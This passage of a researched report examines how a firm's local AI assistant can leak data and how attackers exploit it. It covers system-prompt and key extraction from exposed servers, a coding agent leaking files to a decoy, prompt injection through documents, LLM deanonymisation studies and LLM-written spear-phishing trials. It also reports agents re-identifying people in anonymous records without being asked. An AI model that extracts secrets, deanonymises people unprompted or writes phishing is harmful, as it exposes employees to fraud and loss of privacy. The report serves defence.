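But the evidence would look much the same if document theft were fairly common. Most of the decoys imitated a bare model server or gateway, with no contracts behind it to steal. Anyone who wanted the engineering firm's documents would attack the firm itself, not a decoy. A few of Lenhard's visitors did try to get the system prompt out of the model, and one asked it for internal hostnames and keys, so at least some attackers have thought of asking a model for internal information.

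Mining is also much easier to notice. It keeps the processor busy for days and connects to mining services, and Darktrace's investigation began with signs of this activity. An attacker can steal a document by asking the model a question and reading the answer, which looks like normal use. LeakIX states that Ollama does not log requests by default. Clark adds that the owner of an exposed server is almost by definition not watching it, and that an owner who looked would see a busy machine and an open port, not the complete attack tool that Sysdig saw.

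Even when an organisation notices a theft, the public may not learn of it. European data protection law generally requires the organisation to report a personal data breach within 72 hours of discovering it, but the report goes to a regulator. The organisation may not have to report the theft of a drawing that contains no personal data at all.

An intruder can use stolen keys to reach documents later without going through the model. In May, Sysdig recorded an attacker whose AI agent got from a single software flaw to an internal database in four steps. If an intruder took a database password from the engineering firm's gateway and used it a month later, investigators might well classify the case as an ordinary database theft.

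The clearest recorded leak of working files through an exposed model occurred in August 2026, when a real programmer's coding assistant connected to a decoy run as a fake model server. The decoy had turned up in a service that offered "free" models. OffSeq's *The Coding-Agent Trap* lists what the decoy received, including the session's history, output from the programmer's file system and a list of the tools on their machine. An employee of the engineering firm who connected a coding assistant to such a service would send the firm's files to a stranger, even if the firm's own server were closed to outsiders.

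## Experiments on combining leaked and public information

A passage from the shared drive that looks worthless may still do harm if an attacker combines it with other information, a technique researchers call linkage. Suppose the engineering firm surveys its staff and removes the names before saving the answers to the drive. One answer complains about a manager and mentions the writer's department, office and first day of leave. The firm's website shows who works in which department and office, and a holiday photo on a social network shows when an employee went away. An attacker who combines these details can probably put a name to the complaint, even though no single source contains both.

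### Four uses for a fragment

Attackers can use such facts to work out who somebody is, to learn whom that person trusts, to choose the right moment for an approach, or to make a message sound as if a colleague wrote it. Public and internal sources tend to supply different facts for each use:

| Use | Usually public | Usually internal |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying a person | job title, town, conference talks | leave dates, survey answers, ticket histories |
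| Learning who trusts whom | management pages, tagged colleagues | who e-mails whom, who approves payments |
| Choosing the moment | new jobs, trade fairs, holiday posts | delivery dates, unpaid invoices, planned absences |
| Sounding internal | press releases, names of published projects | ticket numbers, abbreviations, standard phrases |

Leaked and public information can reveal some of the same facts about an organisation. Josephs, Peng and Crawford (2022), in *Communication network dynamics in a large organizational hierarchy*, list studies that inferred employees' rank from the Enron e-mails, some using little more than message counts. *Combining Machine Learning and Social Network Analysis to Reveal the Organizational Structures* (2019) cites work that identified a company's leaders from its employees' social media accounts, so an outsider may be able to reconstruct part of the hierarchy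 without breaking in.

### One complaint and 2,000 employees

Say the department in the survey answer employs 1 in 20 of the firm's staff, the office holds 1 in 5, and 1 in 50 went on leave that day. If the three facts are independent, the expected number of employees who fit all of them is

$$2{,}000\times\frac{1}{20}\times\frac{1}{5}\times\frac{1}{50}=\frac{2{,}000}{5{,}000}=0.4$$

At least one person fits, because somebody wrote the complaint. The figure of 0.4 is roughly the expected number of other people who fit by coincidence. The chance that nobody else fits is about 67%, and an attacker who picked at random among those who fit would name the right person about 82% of the time.

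In a real firm the facts are unlikely to be independent. The correct calculation uses the share of the department that works in that office, and then the share of those people who went on leave that day:

$$N\times P(\text{department})\times P(\text{office}\mid\text{department})\times P(\text{leave}\mid\text{department, office})$$

The result can move a long way in either direction:

| Situation at the firm | Others who fit | Chance that nobody else fits |
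|---|---|---|
| The three facts are independent | 0.4 | 67% |
| The whole department works in that office | 2 | 14% |
| The same, and a quarter of the department went on leave that day | 25 | almost 0 |
| Only 5 of the department's 100 staff work in that office | 0.08 | 92% |

In the second row, the office adds no information because the department already implies it. In the last row, two ordinary facts form a rare combination. Sweeney (2000) warns in *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely* that the frequency of a combination generally can't be predicted from the frequencies of its parts. One of her examples is an Illinois town with only two black women.

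An attacker can look up who fits without calculating any of this. But if their staff list is incomplete, the only person on it who fits may be an innocent colleague.

### From voter lists to language models

The method originated with Sweeney, who bought the voter list of Cambridge, Massachusetts, for $20. The list gave each voter's name, address, postcode, birth date and sex. Hospital data that circulated without names often included postcode, birth date and sex too, so anyone could join the two. AboutMyInfo's *How unique am I?* recounts that she found the medical information of William Weld, a former governor of the state, this way. Using the 1990 census, she estimated that this combination of details was probably unique for 87% of Americans. The share fell to 53% with town instead of postcode, and to 18% with county. Golle, in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US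 Population*, repeated the postcode estimate with the 2000 census and got 63%.

A unique combination identifies a person only if the attacker has a list that includes them. Schneier on Security's *Reidentifying Anonymous Data* (2013) reports a later test on 579 volunteers in a public genetics project who had given all three facts. Sweeney's team named 241 of them (42%), and the project confirmed 97% of the names, allowing for nicknames. Future of Privacy Forum's *New Study Shows Need for De-identification Best Practices* argues that such results don't discredit the removal of identifiers in general. That seems fair to a point, since a full birth date is unusually distinctive and a careful publisher would leave it out.

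Sweeney's method needs two tables with matching columns, but language models can extract personal facts from ordinary writing. Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, gave nine models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked for eight attributes, including location, age and income. GPT-4, then the strongest, got 85.5% right with its first guess. It placed one writer in Melbourne because they mentioned a "hook turn", a traffic manoeuvre associated with that city. The researchers had produced the reference answers themselves by reading the profiles, so the score measures agreement with careful human readers, not verified facts. They point out that the text could also be leaked internal messages, but they didn't test any.

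### Naming the writers of anonymous text

By 2026 researchers had gone from guessing attributes to naming people. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, found 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. They removed names, links and account names from the profiles and gave the rest to an AI agent with web search. It named 226 people correctly (67%) and 25 wrongly, at $1 to $4 per person.

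For a larger test, the researchers built a fixed procedure. A model summarises what each account reveals, and embeddings pick out the 100 Hacker News accounts, from about 89,000, that most resemble a given LinkedIn profile. Two further models choose the best match and rate the confidence of the match. When the researchers kept only the highest-confidence answers, so that 99% were correct, the procedure matched 45.1% of 987 people. An older method that compares fixed attributes matched 0.1%, and embeddings alone matched 4.4%.

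People who link their accounts publicly aren't trying to hide, so these success rates are probably too high for people who are. Success also depends on the amount of text. Lermen and colleagues also matched Reddit users across film forums, allowing one in ten matches to be wrong. They correctly matched 3.1% of the users who had mentioned one film in both places, and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

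Anthropic's published interviews with 1,250 professionals about their use of AI are a more realistic test, because the company removed identifying details before releasing them. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (Li, 2026) linked 6 of 24 scientists' interviews to particular published works. Lermen and colleagues judged that they had identified 9 of 33 scientists, with two wrong answers. Both studies selected interviews that described research projects. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) examined all 1,250 interviews and could verify only 43 matches, or 3.4%.

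Nobody outside Anthropic can check the interviews that produced no match, so Wen and Li also wrote 822 artificial interviews based on the public web pages of real people. The five best of 15 model set-ups identified the person behind 47% to 48% of these interviews. Two of the five used open-weight models, which an attacker can run without any provider watching for misuse. Even without web search, three open-weight models identified the person in 15% to 28% of the interviews from what they had learned in training.

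The models also named many wrong people. Only 18% to 45% of the names that the six strongest set-ups proposed were correct, but this rose to 89% to 97% for names the models marked as high-confidence. An attacker can therefore discard most of the errors by keeping only the high-confidence names, but one who doesn't would attribute statements to people who never made them.

### Linking records without being asked

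An organisation's own assistant can identify someone in anonymous records without being asked to. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave agents two tables of ten records each. One table was anonymous, and exactly one person appeared in both. In some trials the user asked only an ordinary question, such as whether customers who write reviews spend more. Claude 4.5 still identified the shared person in 77% of these trials, and GPT-5 in 13%. When the user asked for a match, the rates rose to 92% for Claude 4.5 and 85% for GPT-5.

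At the engineering firm, a personnel officer who asks the assistant whether unhappy staff take more leave might receive the name of the person who wrote the complaint. An instruction to protect privacy cut accidental matches to 7% or less. But in trials where the user asked about a particular person, it also reduced how often Claude 4.5 completed the legitimate part of the task, from 99% to 45%. GPT-5's rate fell only from 87% to 82%.

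### Collecting public facts about employees

Attackers can also automate the collection of public facts. *An LLM Agent-based Framework for Whaling Countermeasures* (2026), a defensive project, uses agents to build profiles of university staff. The profiles cover grants, courses, talks, committee work, social media accounts and the channels each person seems to prefer. *LLM agents security duality* (2026) cites a system that collected e-mail addresses from the web with 95.9% accuracy and phone numbers with 71.4%. A phone number from one of the firm's support tickets would therefore be more useful to an attacker than an e-mail address.

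In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing*, Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh (2026) studied 3,268 posts from 200 public Instagram accounts. Most of the useful information appeared in a user's first few posts, and they estimate that an attacker needs only 10 to 15 posts. The language models used very little of this information when writing deceptive e-mails. The e-mails contained between 17 and 50 names of people, places, organisations and the like, but only one or two came from the target's posts. The models had invented most of the others.

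These systems have had fairly easy tests. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026) reviews a group of studies on automated collection and finds that none included sources in other languages or pages manipulated to mislead the collector.

### What internal material adds

Nearly all of these experiments link public material to other public material. Wen and Li built their interviews from pages that a search could find, so there was always a link to find. A leaked maintenance note may have no counterpart on the web.

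The experiment most like a real leak used ChatGPT conversations. Ko and colleagues selected 30 that touched on private matters, masked names, e-mail addresses and file paths, and gave them to an agent with web search. The only person they could confirm it had identified was a member of their own group. That is a low success rate for conversations chosen because they seemed promising, although several may have come from the same person, so there may have been fewer than 30 people to identify.

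Other evidence suggests that a company leak would be easier to exploit, because the attacker already knows the employer and so has fewer candidates to consider. In the LinkedIn experiment, at 90% precision, the procedure matched 68% of people when there were 1,000 candidates and 55% when there were 89,000. A firm of 2,000 people is near the lower end of that range, where matching is easier. Many internal documents also name people, so identification is a problem mainly for records the firm believes to be anonymous, such as the survey.

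Researchers have measured the other three uses much less. *Can LLM Agents Simulate Dynamic Networks?* (2026) simulated an organisation's e-mail and found that detection software had more trouble with deceptive messages that imitated a manager or a contact in another team than with ones that imitated a teammate. This supports the idea that knowing who trusts whom is valuable, but the organisation was artificial and the test involved no human readers. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) is more relevant because it shows people messages with four increasing levels of workplace detail. Its premise is that details can also backfire, since a recipient who spots a wrong one will doubt the rest. An attacker with accurate internal facts would avoid that risk, but one who used invented details, like those in the Instagram experiment, would not.

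The behaviour of real attackers gives some reason for doubt. *Detecting and Characterizing Lateral Phishing at Scale* (2019) examined attackers who had taken over employees' e-mail accounts and so could see whom each victim wrote to. Of these attackers, 63 (40.9%) mostly wrote to people with no close connection to the account or its organisation, while another 44 used the account's recent contacts. The attackers who ignored the information in the account may have found it too laborious to read, and a language model now removes much of that labour. Public information has a mixed record too. In *Analyzing Social and Stylometric Features to Identify Spear phishing Emails* (2014), information from recipients' LinkedIn profiles didn't help software tell targeted deceptive messages from other mail.

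### Why removing names is not enough

The survey answer contained no name. Automatic redaction tools look for items such as names, places and dates, but a phrase like "the only one on nights at the coast" contains few or none of these. Krčo, Yao and colleagues (2026) found in *RAT-Bench* that even the best tools often leave enough indirect clues to identify someone. In the experiment by Staab and colleagues, GPT-4 still inferred the location about 55% of the time after a commercial tool had removed every place name it detected, down from 86% before.

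Wen and Li tried several remedies on 143 of their interviews in which at least one model had already identified the person. Masking names and similar items changed 0.42% of the characters and cut the models' average success from 75% to 62%, but at least one model still identified 85% of the people. Replacing revealing details with false ones cut the average to 34%, though some models detected the contradictions and treated them as transcription errors. Telling the model to protect privacy cut the average to 22%, but this does not protect against an attacker who writes the instructions.

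Stronger redaction destroys information that somebody may need. Li, Wen and Li (2026), in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, measured both effects on 53 of the Anthropic interviews that an agent had been able to identify. They checked how many combinations of a fact about the interviewee and something the person said were still recoverable after redaction. The ranges cover three attacking models:

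| Method | People identified, of 53 | Information kept |
|---|---|---|
| Masking names and similar items | 26–40 | 95.6% |
| A short request to a language model to anonymise | 11–18 | 87.0% |
| An earlier method that rewrites repeatedly | 10–12 | 66.3% |
| AURA, their own method, with an open-weight model | 2–7 | 76.1% |
| Differentially private rewriting, strictest setting | 0 | 0% |
| Differentially private rewriting, loosest setting | 4–10 | 59.3% |

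AURA first uses a model with web search to find details that could identify the writer, then rewrites only the risky passages. The rewriting can run on the firm's own server, but the searches could send details of the confidential text to an outside search engine.

How much the firm loses by removing details depends on what it uses the text for. Without the leave date, 20 people would fit the survey answer if the figures are treated as independent. If the firm gave only the quarter of the year, and a fifth of the staff took leave in that quarter, four would fit, and anyone studying morale could still see seasonal patterns. A support ticket leaves less room for this, because an engineer settling a claim needs the date to tell whether a seal failed under warranty, the customer's role to tell who could authorise the repair, and the relationship between the two companies to tell who has to pay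 for it.

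## Trials of targeted phishing on people

An attacker who has combined leaked and public facts about the engineering firm's staff still has to get an employee to act on a message. Phishing means sending deceptive messages to obtain, for example, passwords or money. In spear phishing, the attacker writes each message for one person or a small group, using facts about them. Researchers measure how often this works by sending people harmless imitations of these messages.

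### How the trials work

In most of these trials, researchers randomly assign people to groups, send each group a different kind of message and compare how many people click the link in it. The link leads to a harmless page that records the visit. Because the groups are random, a large difference between big groups probably comes from the messages.

Consent is difficult to arrange because people who know they are in a phishing test read their e-mail more warily. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues told volunteers to expect targeted marketing e-mails and explained the deception afterwards. Trials on employees are often part of a compulsory security exercise, so nobody asks staff for individual consent. Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues wrote e-mails based on people's Instagram posts but had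 ethical concerns about testing them on those people, so they instead asked study participants to rate how suspicious such e-mails looked.

Trials also differ in what they count as failure. *Lateral Phishing with Large Language Models* (Bethany, Galiopoulos and colleagues, 2024) tested 9,129 employees of a large public university. Half of them opened the message, 11.5% clicked the link and 5.1% entered data on the page behind it, so the trial's failure rate depends on which of these is counted. Clicking is the most common measure, though for many attackers it is only a step towards a password or a payment. None of the trials went as far as a payment.

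The choice of message can matter even more. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports that 1% to 2% of staff at one healthcare organisation clicked on some fake messages, while up to 30% clicked on others. Click rates are therefore useful mainly for comparing groups within one trial.

### An early trial with 101 volunteers

Heiding and colleagues recruited 101 people, mainly through university campuses and mailing lists, and divided them at random into four groups. The control group received an ordinary scam e-mail, and 12% clicked. A second group received an e-mail written by human experts, and 54% clicked.

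For the other two groups, an AI agent searched the web for each person and wrote a profile. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model of the time, then wrote an e-mail about that person's work. Of those who received these e-mails unedited, 54% clicked. In the last group, a human could correct the profile or the e-mail before it was sent, and 56% clicked.

Of the profiles, 88% were accurate and useful, 8% described the right person but contained little useful information, and 4% described somebody else. The volunteers had stated their university and field when they signed up, which made them easier to find. The automated process cost about four cents per e-mail. A human took about 34 minutes to do the same work.

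This trial is weak evidence that AI matches human experts. Each group had about 25 people, so a measured rate of 54% is compatible with a true rate from roughly 35% to 72%. The experts also sent everyone in their group the same invitation to join a research project, so the trial did not compare AI with experts who research each target. The measured rates could be too high because the volunteers had agreed to receive targeted e-mails. They could also be too low, since 41 volunteers showed no sign of activity and may not have read their e-mail.

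In an earlier trial with 112 participants, described in Schneier on Security's *AI Will Increase the Quantity—and Quality—of Phishing Scams*, e-mails written by GPT-4 got clicks from 37% of recipients and e-mails written with an expert method got clicks from 74%. Experts using the same method in the later trial reached only 54%, so the AI's apparent improvement from 37% to 54% may be partly due to differences between the trials. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*, report the same four click rates as the later trial, from 101 participants, so their article does not independently confirm its results.

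### A trial with 7,741 university employees

Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, ran a much larger trial at TU Braunschweig, a German university. Their software searched the web for each employee's e-mail address and found information linked to 4,010 of the 7,741 addresses. Open-weight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, running on Ollama with a single graphics card, then wrote profiles and personalised e-mails for about three cents each. For 100 employees, a senior researcher did this by hand from the same kind of public information, spending seven minutes on each. Most of the others received one of two generic e-mails:

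| E-mail | Delivered | Clicked | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised by local models | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Personalised by hand | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |
| Generic, written by GPT-4o | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
| Generic, written by hand | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |

(Czybik and colleagues give the first rate as 10.0%, which is the share of e-mails sent, not delivered.)

The researchers conclude that personalisation almost tripled the click rate, but this probably overstates its effect. Everyone who received a personalised e-mail had some information about them online, whereas most recipients of the generic e-mails had none. The researchers also sent generic e-mails to 600 people who did have information online, and these people clicked more often than the rest. Depending on how much information there was about them, 5.6% to 7.6% clicked on the generic e-mail written by GPT-4o and 3.3% to 6.1%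 on the one written by a person. The click rate for personalised e-mails was roughly 1.5 to 2 times the rate among these 600 people.

More information did not make the e-mails more effective. About 12% of people with short or medium-length profiles clicked, but only 6.3% of those with the longest profiles did. The models tended to paraphrase the long profiles, which lost the specific details. The human writer did more than twice as well as the models, which suggests that choosing the right fact matters more than having many.

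An attacker today could probably exceed the models' 10%. The models were small, and ChatGPT produced better profiles when the researchers tried it on a few consenting people. The university had also warned all staff of the phishing exercise a week in advance. The researchers had their e-mails bypass the spam filter, but this probably made little difference, because in a test the filter flagged only 1 of 3,949 e-mails.

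### What inside knowledge adds

The e-mails in Braunschweig came from outside addresses and used only public facts. An intruder may be able to write from a colleague's account instead, which is called lateral phishing. Bethany and colleagues imitated this with messages that seemed to come from inside the university. GPT-4 and a communications professional each wrote three messages. The table combines the results for the two writers:

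| Apparent sender and subject | Opened | Clicked | Entered data |
|---|---|---|---|
| The recipient's supervisor, about professional development | 61.8% | 21.5% | 10.9% |
| A university office, about glasses for a solar eclipse | 38.1% | 8.4% | 3.3% |
| An unknown colleague, with a job offer | 51.1% | 4.7% | 1.1% |

Employees were about ten times as likely to enter data when a message appeared to come from their supervisor as when it appeared to come from an unknown colleague. The sender may not explain the whole difference, because the messages also had different subjects and fake job offers were the most common phishing trick at this university. Who wrote the text mattered much less. GPT-4 and the professional did equally well with the supervisor message, and GPT-4 did better with the eclipse message.

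The gap has large consequences when an attacker writes to several people. If 20 recipients each independently have a 10.9% chance of entering data, the chance that at least one does is 90%. If each has a 1.1% chance, it is about 20%.

Of the people who entered data, 34 answered a questionnaire, and only one reported not having checked the message first. The others had looked at details such as the sender's address and the wording, but a message from an internal address would pass the address check. Some had, by coincidence, discussed professional development with their supervisor earlier the same day. An attacker who could read the engineering firm's e-mail or its assistant's log could time a message to follow such a conversation.

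The trial that comes closest to isolating the effect of inside information is *Engineered Persuasion*. Its 180 participants, all working adults in the United States, supplied facts about their own jobs, and GPT-4o used them to write e-mails at four levels of detail. The participants knew that the e-mails were fake. They rated how convincing each one was and chose what they would do with it:

| Facts available to the model | Convincing (0–100) | Would open the link |
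|---|---|---|
| Employer | 56.6 | 31.9% |
| The above, plus name and job title | 59.5 | 36.4% |
| The above, plus duties | 60.7 | 36.3% |
| The above, plus a colleague and a shared project | 64.3 | 43.0% |

For opening the link, only the last level differed clearly from the first. Of the facts in this table, a colleague's name and a current project are also the ones an outsider would most likely need internal documents to learn. The increase is modest, though, and people may act differently when busy at work than they do in a survey.

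Wrong details made people suspicious. One participant rejected an e-mail that mentioned lesson plans because they didn't write any. Participants also distrusted requests that would normally have reached them by phone or through Microsoft Teams. Someone who had read the firm's internal messages could avoid both mistakes. Among participants who would not have opened the link, 37% would have reported the e-mail at the lowest level of detail and 28% at the highest, so a well-informed attacker might also go unnoticed for longer.

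*Detecting and Characterizing Lateral Phishing at Scale* studied real intruders who took over 154 accounts in 2018 and sent phishing messages from them. Few used what they could have learned from the accounts. The message contained something specific to the recipient or the organisation in only 7% of incidents, and it addressed the recipient by name in only three incidents. At least 11% of the attackers took over another account. The typical successful attacker gained one account for every 542 of the account owner's colleagues they wrote to, which would mean about four accounts at a firm of 2,000. The researchers could count a victim only if the victim's account also went on to send phishing, so the attackers probably took over more accounts than these figures show.

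Some of these attackers put in more effort, and 27 replied to reassure recipients who wrote back to ask whether a message was genuine. Language models now make this extra work easy, so the 2018 figures may understate the present danger.

Inside knowledge might be most valuable in payment fraud, but the evidence consists of incidents and complaints. At the university that Bethany and colleagues studied, an attacker used hijacked accounts to target senior staff, aiming to divert payments to an overseas account, and set up mailbox rules to hide the messages. The attack affected seven accounts, and the university estimated its costs at $73,500. *Engineered Persuasion* cites FBI complaint data in which business e-mail compromise, where a fraudster typically poses as an executive or supplier, caused the highest median losses. Neither source shows how much more often people pay when a fake invoice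 quotes real correspondence.

### From a leaking model to a successful deception

None of these trials began with material taken from a leaking model. Czybik and colleagues compare their trial with nine earlier studies of phishing with language models and describe none of them as starting that way. Researchers have tested extraction, linkage and persuasion separately, so the success rate of the complete attack is unknown.

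Multiplying the separate rates would not give a reliable estimate. Extraction experiments count every passage equally, although most passages would be useless in a deceptive e-mail. The participants in *Engineered Persuasion* supplied correct details about their own jobs, whereas a leaking model may return outdated or invented details.

The engineering firm could measure the risk directly. A tester with a contractor's login would extract what facts they could from the assistant. Half the staff, chosen at random, would then receive phishing messages based on public facts, and the other half the same messages with the extracted facts added. The difference in how many people entered a password would show how much the leak would help an attacker. But the firm might reasonably decide against a test that uses confidential documents to deceive its own staff.

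### How much staff training helps

Many organisations train staff by sending fake phishing e-mails and showing a short lesson to anyone who clicks. Ho and colleagues tested this on more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health over eight months in 2023, with ten different messages. They randomly assigned employees to one of four kinds of lesson or to a control group, whose members saw only an error page when they clicked. Each lesson was either a fixed page or an interactive exercise, and either general or adapted to the message the employee had clicked on.

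The lessons reduced the average failure rate by only 2%. Employees who had recently completed the organisation's annual security course did no better than those who had taken it longer ago.

One reason is that few people received much training. Employees saw a lesson only if they clicked, and only about 10% did in a typical month, although over 56% clicked at least once during the trial. They spent less than ten seconds on more than half of the lessons they saw and completed fewer than a quarter. Those who finished interactive lessons were 19% less likely to click on a later message, but they may have been more careful to begin with, so the lessons might not be the cause.

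Other trials also found little or no benefit from training. In *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), which covered about 14,000 employees, half of the participants were offered a lesson after clicking, and more of them went on to click repeatedly (801, compared with 647 in the other half). *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024) found that lessons delivered later worked as well as immediate ones and that rewards did not help. Ho and colleagues note that trained staff in that study did no better than staff who were only warned about the consequences of failing again, so the reminder may matter more than the lesson. Rozema and Davis (2025) also found training ineffective and advise organisations to expect little from it.

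Training companies disagree with such studies. In SC Media's *Does cybersecurity awareness training deliver any value?*, Roger Grimes of KnowBe4, which supplied UC San Diego Health's annual course, calls them limited and says they don't run training as the company recommends. He reports that click rates among KnowBe4's customers fall from more than 30% to under 5% with training and tests at least once a month. Grimes acknowledges his bias, but a larger problem is that he cites no untrained control group. At UC San Diego Health, changing only the message could move the click rate between about 1% and 30%, so a fall this large could occur without anyone learning anything.

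The same doubt applies to *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025), for which researchers sent employees more than 13,000 fake e-mails throughout 2024. The e-mails sent before any mandatory training used different messages from the later ones, so a change in the failure rate could come from the messages rather than the training. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) summarises better evidence of a benefit, from a 2017 experiment with 355 students and staff at a university. Mindfulness training made participants less likely to fall for a fake request for their login details ten days later, compared with either rule-based training or no training. Ten days is a short period, and Ho and colleagues cite research in which the benefit of a training session disappeared within a month.

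The failure rate in a typical month at UC San Diego Health was roughly 10%. If training halved that rate, an attacker who wrote to 20 people would still fool at least one of them 64% of the time, down from 88%. This assumes that the recipients act independently. In practice, one may warn the others or alert the IT department, and Rozema and Davis found signs that such collective behaviour protects an organisation.

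## Defensive practice across the whole system

If training hardly changes how many employees fall for a deceptive message, the firm needs defences that still work after somebody has fallen for one. It also needs defences that still work after a model has been deceived. Most of these defences are ordinary IT security applied to unfamiliar software, but few businesses with an interest in AI report having any of them.

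### How many organisations manage the risk

The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology surveyed 2,112 businesses in late 2025. Its *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) found that 31% were using AI, adopting it or actively considering it. Of that group, 24% had security practices to manage AI's risks, 38% planned to introduce some within a year and 31% had no plans to. Only about 7% of all businesses therefore had both an interest in AI and a practice for securing it.

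The share may be higher among organisations that already run AI, because the group includes businesses that were still considering it. But respondents decided what counted as a practice, so a rule against pasting customer data into a chatbot may have counted as much as a well-secured server. DSIT did not ask where the models ran.

The same survey covers several ordinary controls that a local deployment depends on. These are the percentages of businesses that had them:

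| Control | All businesses | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any two-factor sign-in | 47 | 79 | 90 |
| A policy of installing security updates within 14 days | 34 | 56 | 73 |
| A formal incident response plan | 25 | 57 | 76 |
| Reviews of direct suppliers' security | 15 | 30 | 48 |

The engineering firm, with 2,000 staff, counts as large. Only 155 large businesses took part, so the last column could be off by several points. Even so, a firm of this size probably has two-factor sign-in, and there is a fair chance it has no deadline for updates.

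### What official guidance recommends

The official guidance closest to the firm's situation dates from April 2024 and is for organisations that run AI systems somebody else built. CISA's *Joint Guidance on Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024) announces this guidance, which comes from the US National Security Agency (NSA), the US cyber defence agency CISA, the FBI and agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. Much of it is standard practice for any server, and the recommendations SecurityWeek lists include logging, patching, secure deletion and disaster recovery. The NSA and its partners added guidance on AI data in May 2025. A year later they published *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, which CISA (2026) announced on 1 May.

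The German and French cyber security agencies, BSI and ANSSI, base their advice on zero trust, the principle that no user or program counts as safe merely because it is inside the organisation's network. They advise organisations to limit a language model system's access rights, make its decisions transparent and have people supervise the critical ones. ANSSI's *Design Principles for LLM-based Systems with Zero Trust* (2026) summarises the agencies' joint paper, published in August 2025.

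These bodies broadly agree that attackers will sometimes fool the model, so ordinary software around it has to limit the damage. In 2024 the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, similarly advised keeping decisions about who may do what outside the model, according to Campus Technology's *Cloud Security Alliance* (2024). In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), writes that prompt injection may never be fully preventable. He suggests that an organisation that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may not have a good use for a language model.

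Recommendations differ on how much an agent should be allowed to do. PAI Platform's *Five Eyes Agencies Issue Joint Guidance on Careful Adoption of Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the agencies want organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Read strictly, that rules out the firm's assistant, which reads client contracts and sends e-mail. BSI and ANSSI would accept more, provided a person supervises critical decisions. David C favours a rule that Willison helped to formulate: when a model processes text from some party, it keeps only the privileges that party should have. The assistant could then open contracts for an engineer, but would lose access to them and to the e-mail tool as soon as it read a supplier's quotation.

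BSI and David C also differ in emphasis on filters. BSI includes them among its recommended measures, and Security Affairs' *Germany’s BSI issues guidelines to counter evasion attacks targeting LLMs* reports that such measures make attacks harder but do not make a system immune. David C is warier because attackers can rephrase a command in endless ways, and he advises buyers to beware of any product that claims to stop prompt injection.

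In August 2026, OWASP, a volunteer organisation that publishes security guidance for software developers, released a new list of the ten main risks to language model applications (OWASP, 2026). To try to check expert opinion against incidents, it based three quarters of the ranking on a vote among practitioners and one quarter on a collection of 7,714 incidents, according to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026). Prompt injection came first, but it would have dropped out of the top ten on incidents alone. OWASP attributes its low incident ranking to defenders working hard on it, so that fewer successful attacks become public. Another possible explanation is that public databases are better at recording software errors than attacks whose victims notice nothing, and the incident counts cannot show which explanation is right.

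### Deciding what data to include

Data that the firm leaves out of the system cannot leak from it. The engineers ask about seals, contracts and past faults, so personnel files and staff surveys don't belong in the index. Suppliers' quotations are harder to decide on, because engineers may need them but they could contain hidden instructions. If the firm includes them, it should keep them in a separate index for an assistant that has no tools and cannot open contracts.

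Facts about particular customers belong in the retrieval system, not the weights. A retrieval system can show a ticket to one employee, hide it from another and delete it on request. A fine-tuned model uses the same weights for everyone, and the only dependable way to remove a ticket is to retrain the model without it. If the firm still wants to fine-tune, for instance to teach the model its house style, it can remove customer details from the training data first and consider private training, which prevented extraction in the experiments above but reduced accuracy.

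The training file needs protection too. Digital Watch's *NSA and allies set AI data security standards* lists the agencies' 2025 recommendations, including encryption, access rights based on data sensitivity, and digital signatures on dataset updates. The ticket file's owner signs it by using a secret key to compute a short code from its contents. If somebody later changes a ticket, the code no longer matches. This reveals tampering by an insider after approval, but not a malicious ticket that was already in the file when the owner signed it. After training, the firm should delete the file or move it to a protected archive.

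### Checking reading rights before the search

A contractor with a valid login is the attacker most likely to get a salary list just by asking for it. The vector store does not inherit the drive's access rules, so the indexing software has to label each passage with the groups that may open the original document. When the contractor asks a question, the application looks up their groups in the login system, and the store searches only the passages those groups may read. The application must never take the user's identity from the conversation, where anyone can claim to be a director.

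OWASP's *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses* recommends vector stores that enforce permissions in this way, and strict partitions between classes of users. A firm might, for example, give the personnel department its own store, so that an error in the permission filter cannot mix salary files with pump manuals. The firm then has one more database to maintain.

Copied permissions go out of date. If a manager takes a contractor off a project at nine in the morning and the vector store doesn't update its permissions until midnight, the assistant would keep quoting the project's files to the contractor all day. The application can mostly fix this by checking the drive's current permissions for each document the search returns, just before it builds the prompt. If the user can no longer open a document, the application should exclude it and search again, so that a missing result doesn't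 reveal that something was withheld.

The drive's permissions may also be wrong. A salary list in a folder open to all staff can go unnoticed for years among thousands of files, but an assistant may find it with one question. The firm should look for such folders before it indexes anything. It can then test the filter by creating a document with an invented word, saving it in a restricted folder, and asking the assistant about the word from an account without access. If the answer explains the word or cites the file, the filter has failed. The test should include shared conversations and caches, where restricted text may remain after a colleague with access asks about it.

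None of this helps against an intruder who has a director's password, or against text planted in a document that the engineer is allowed to read.

### Closing the server to strangers

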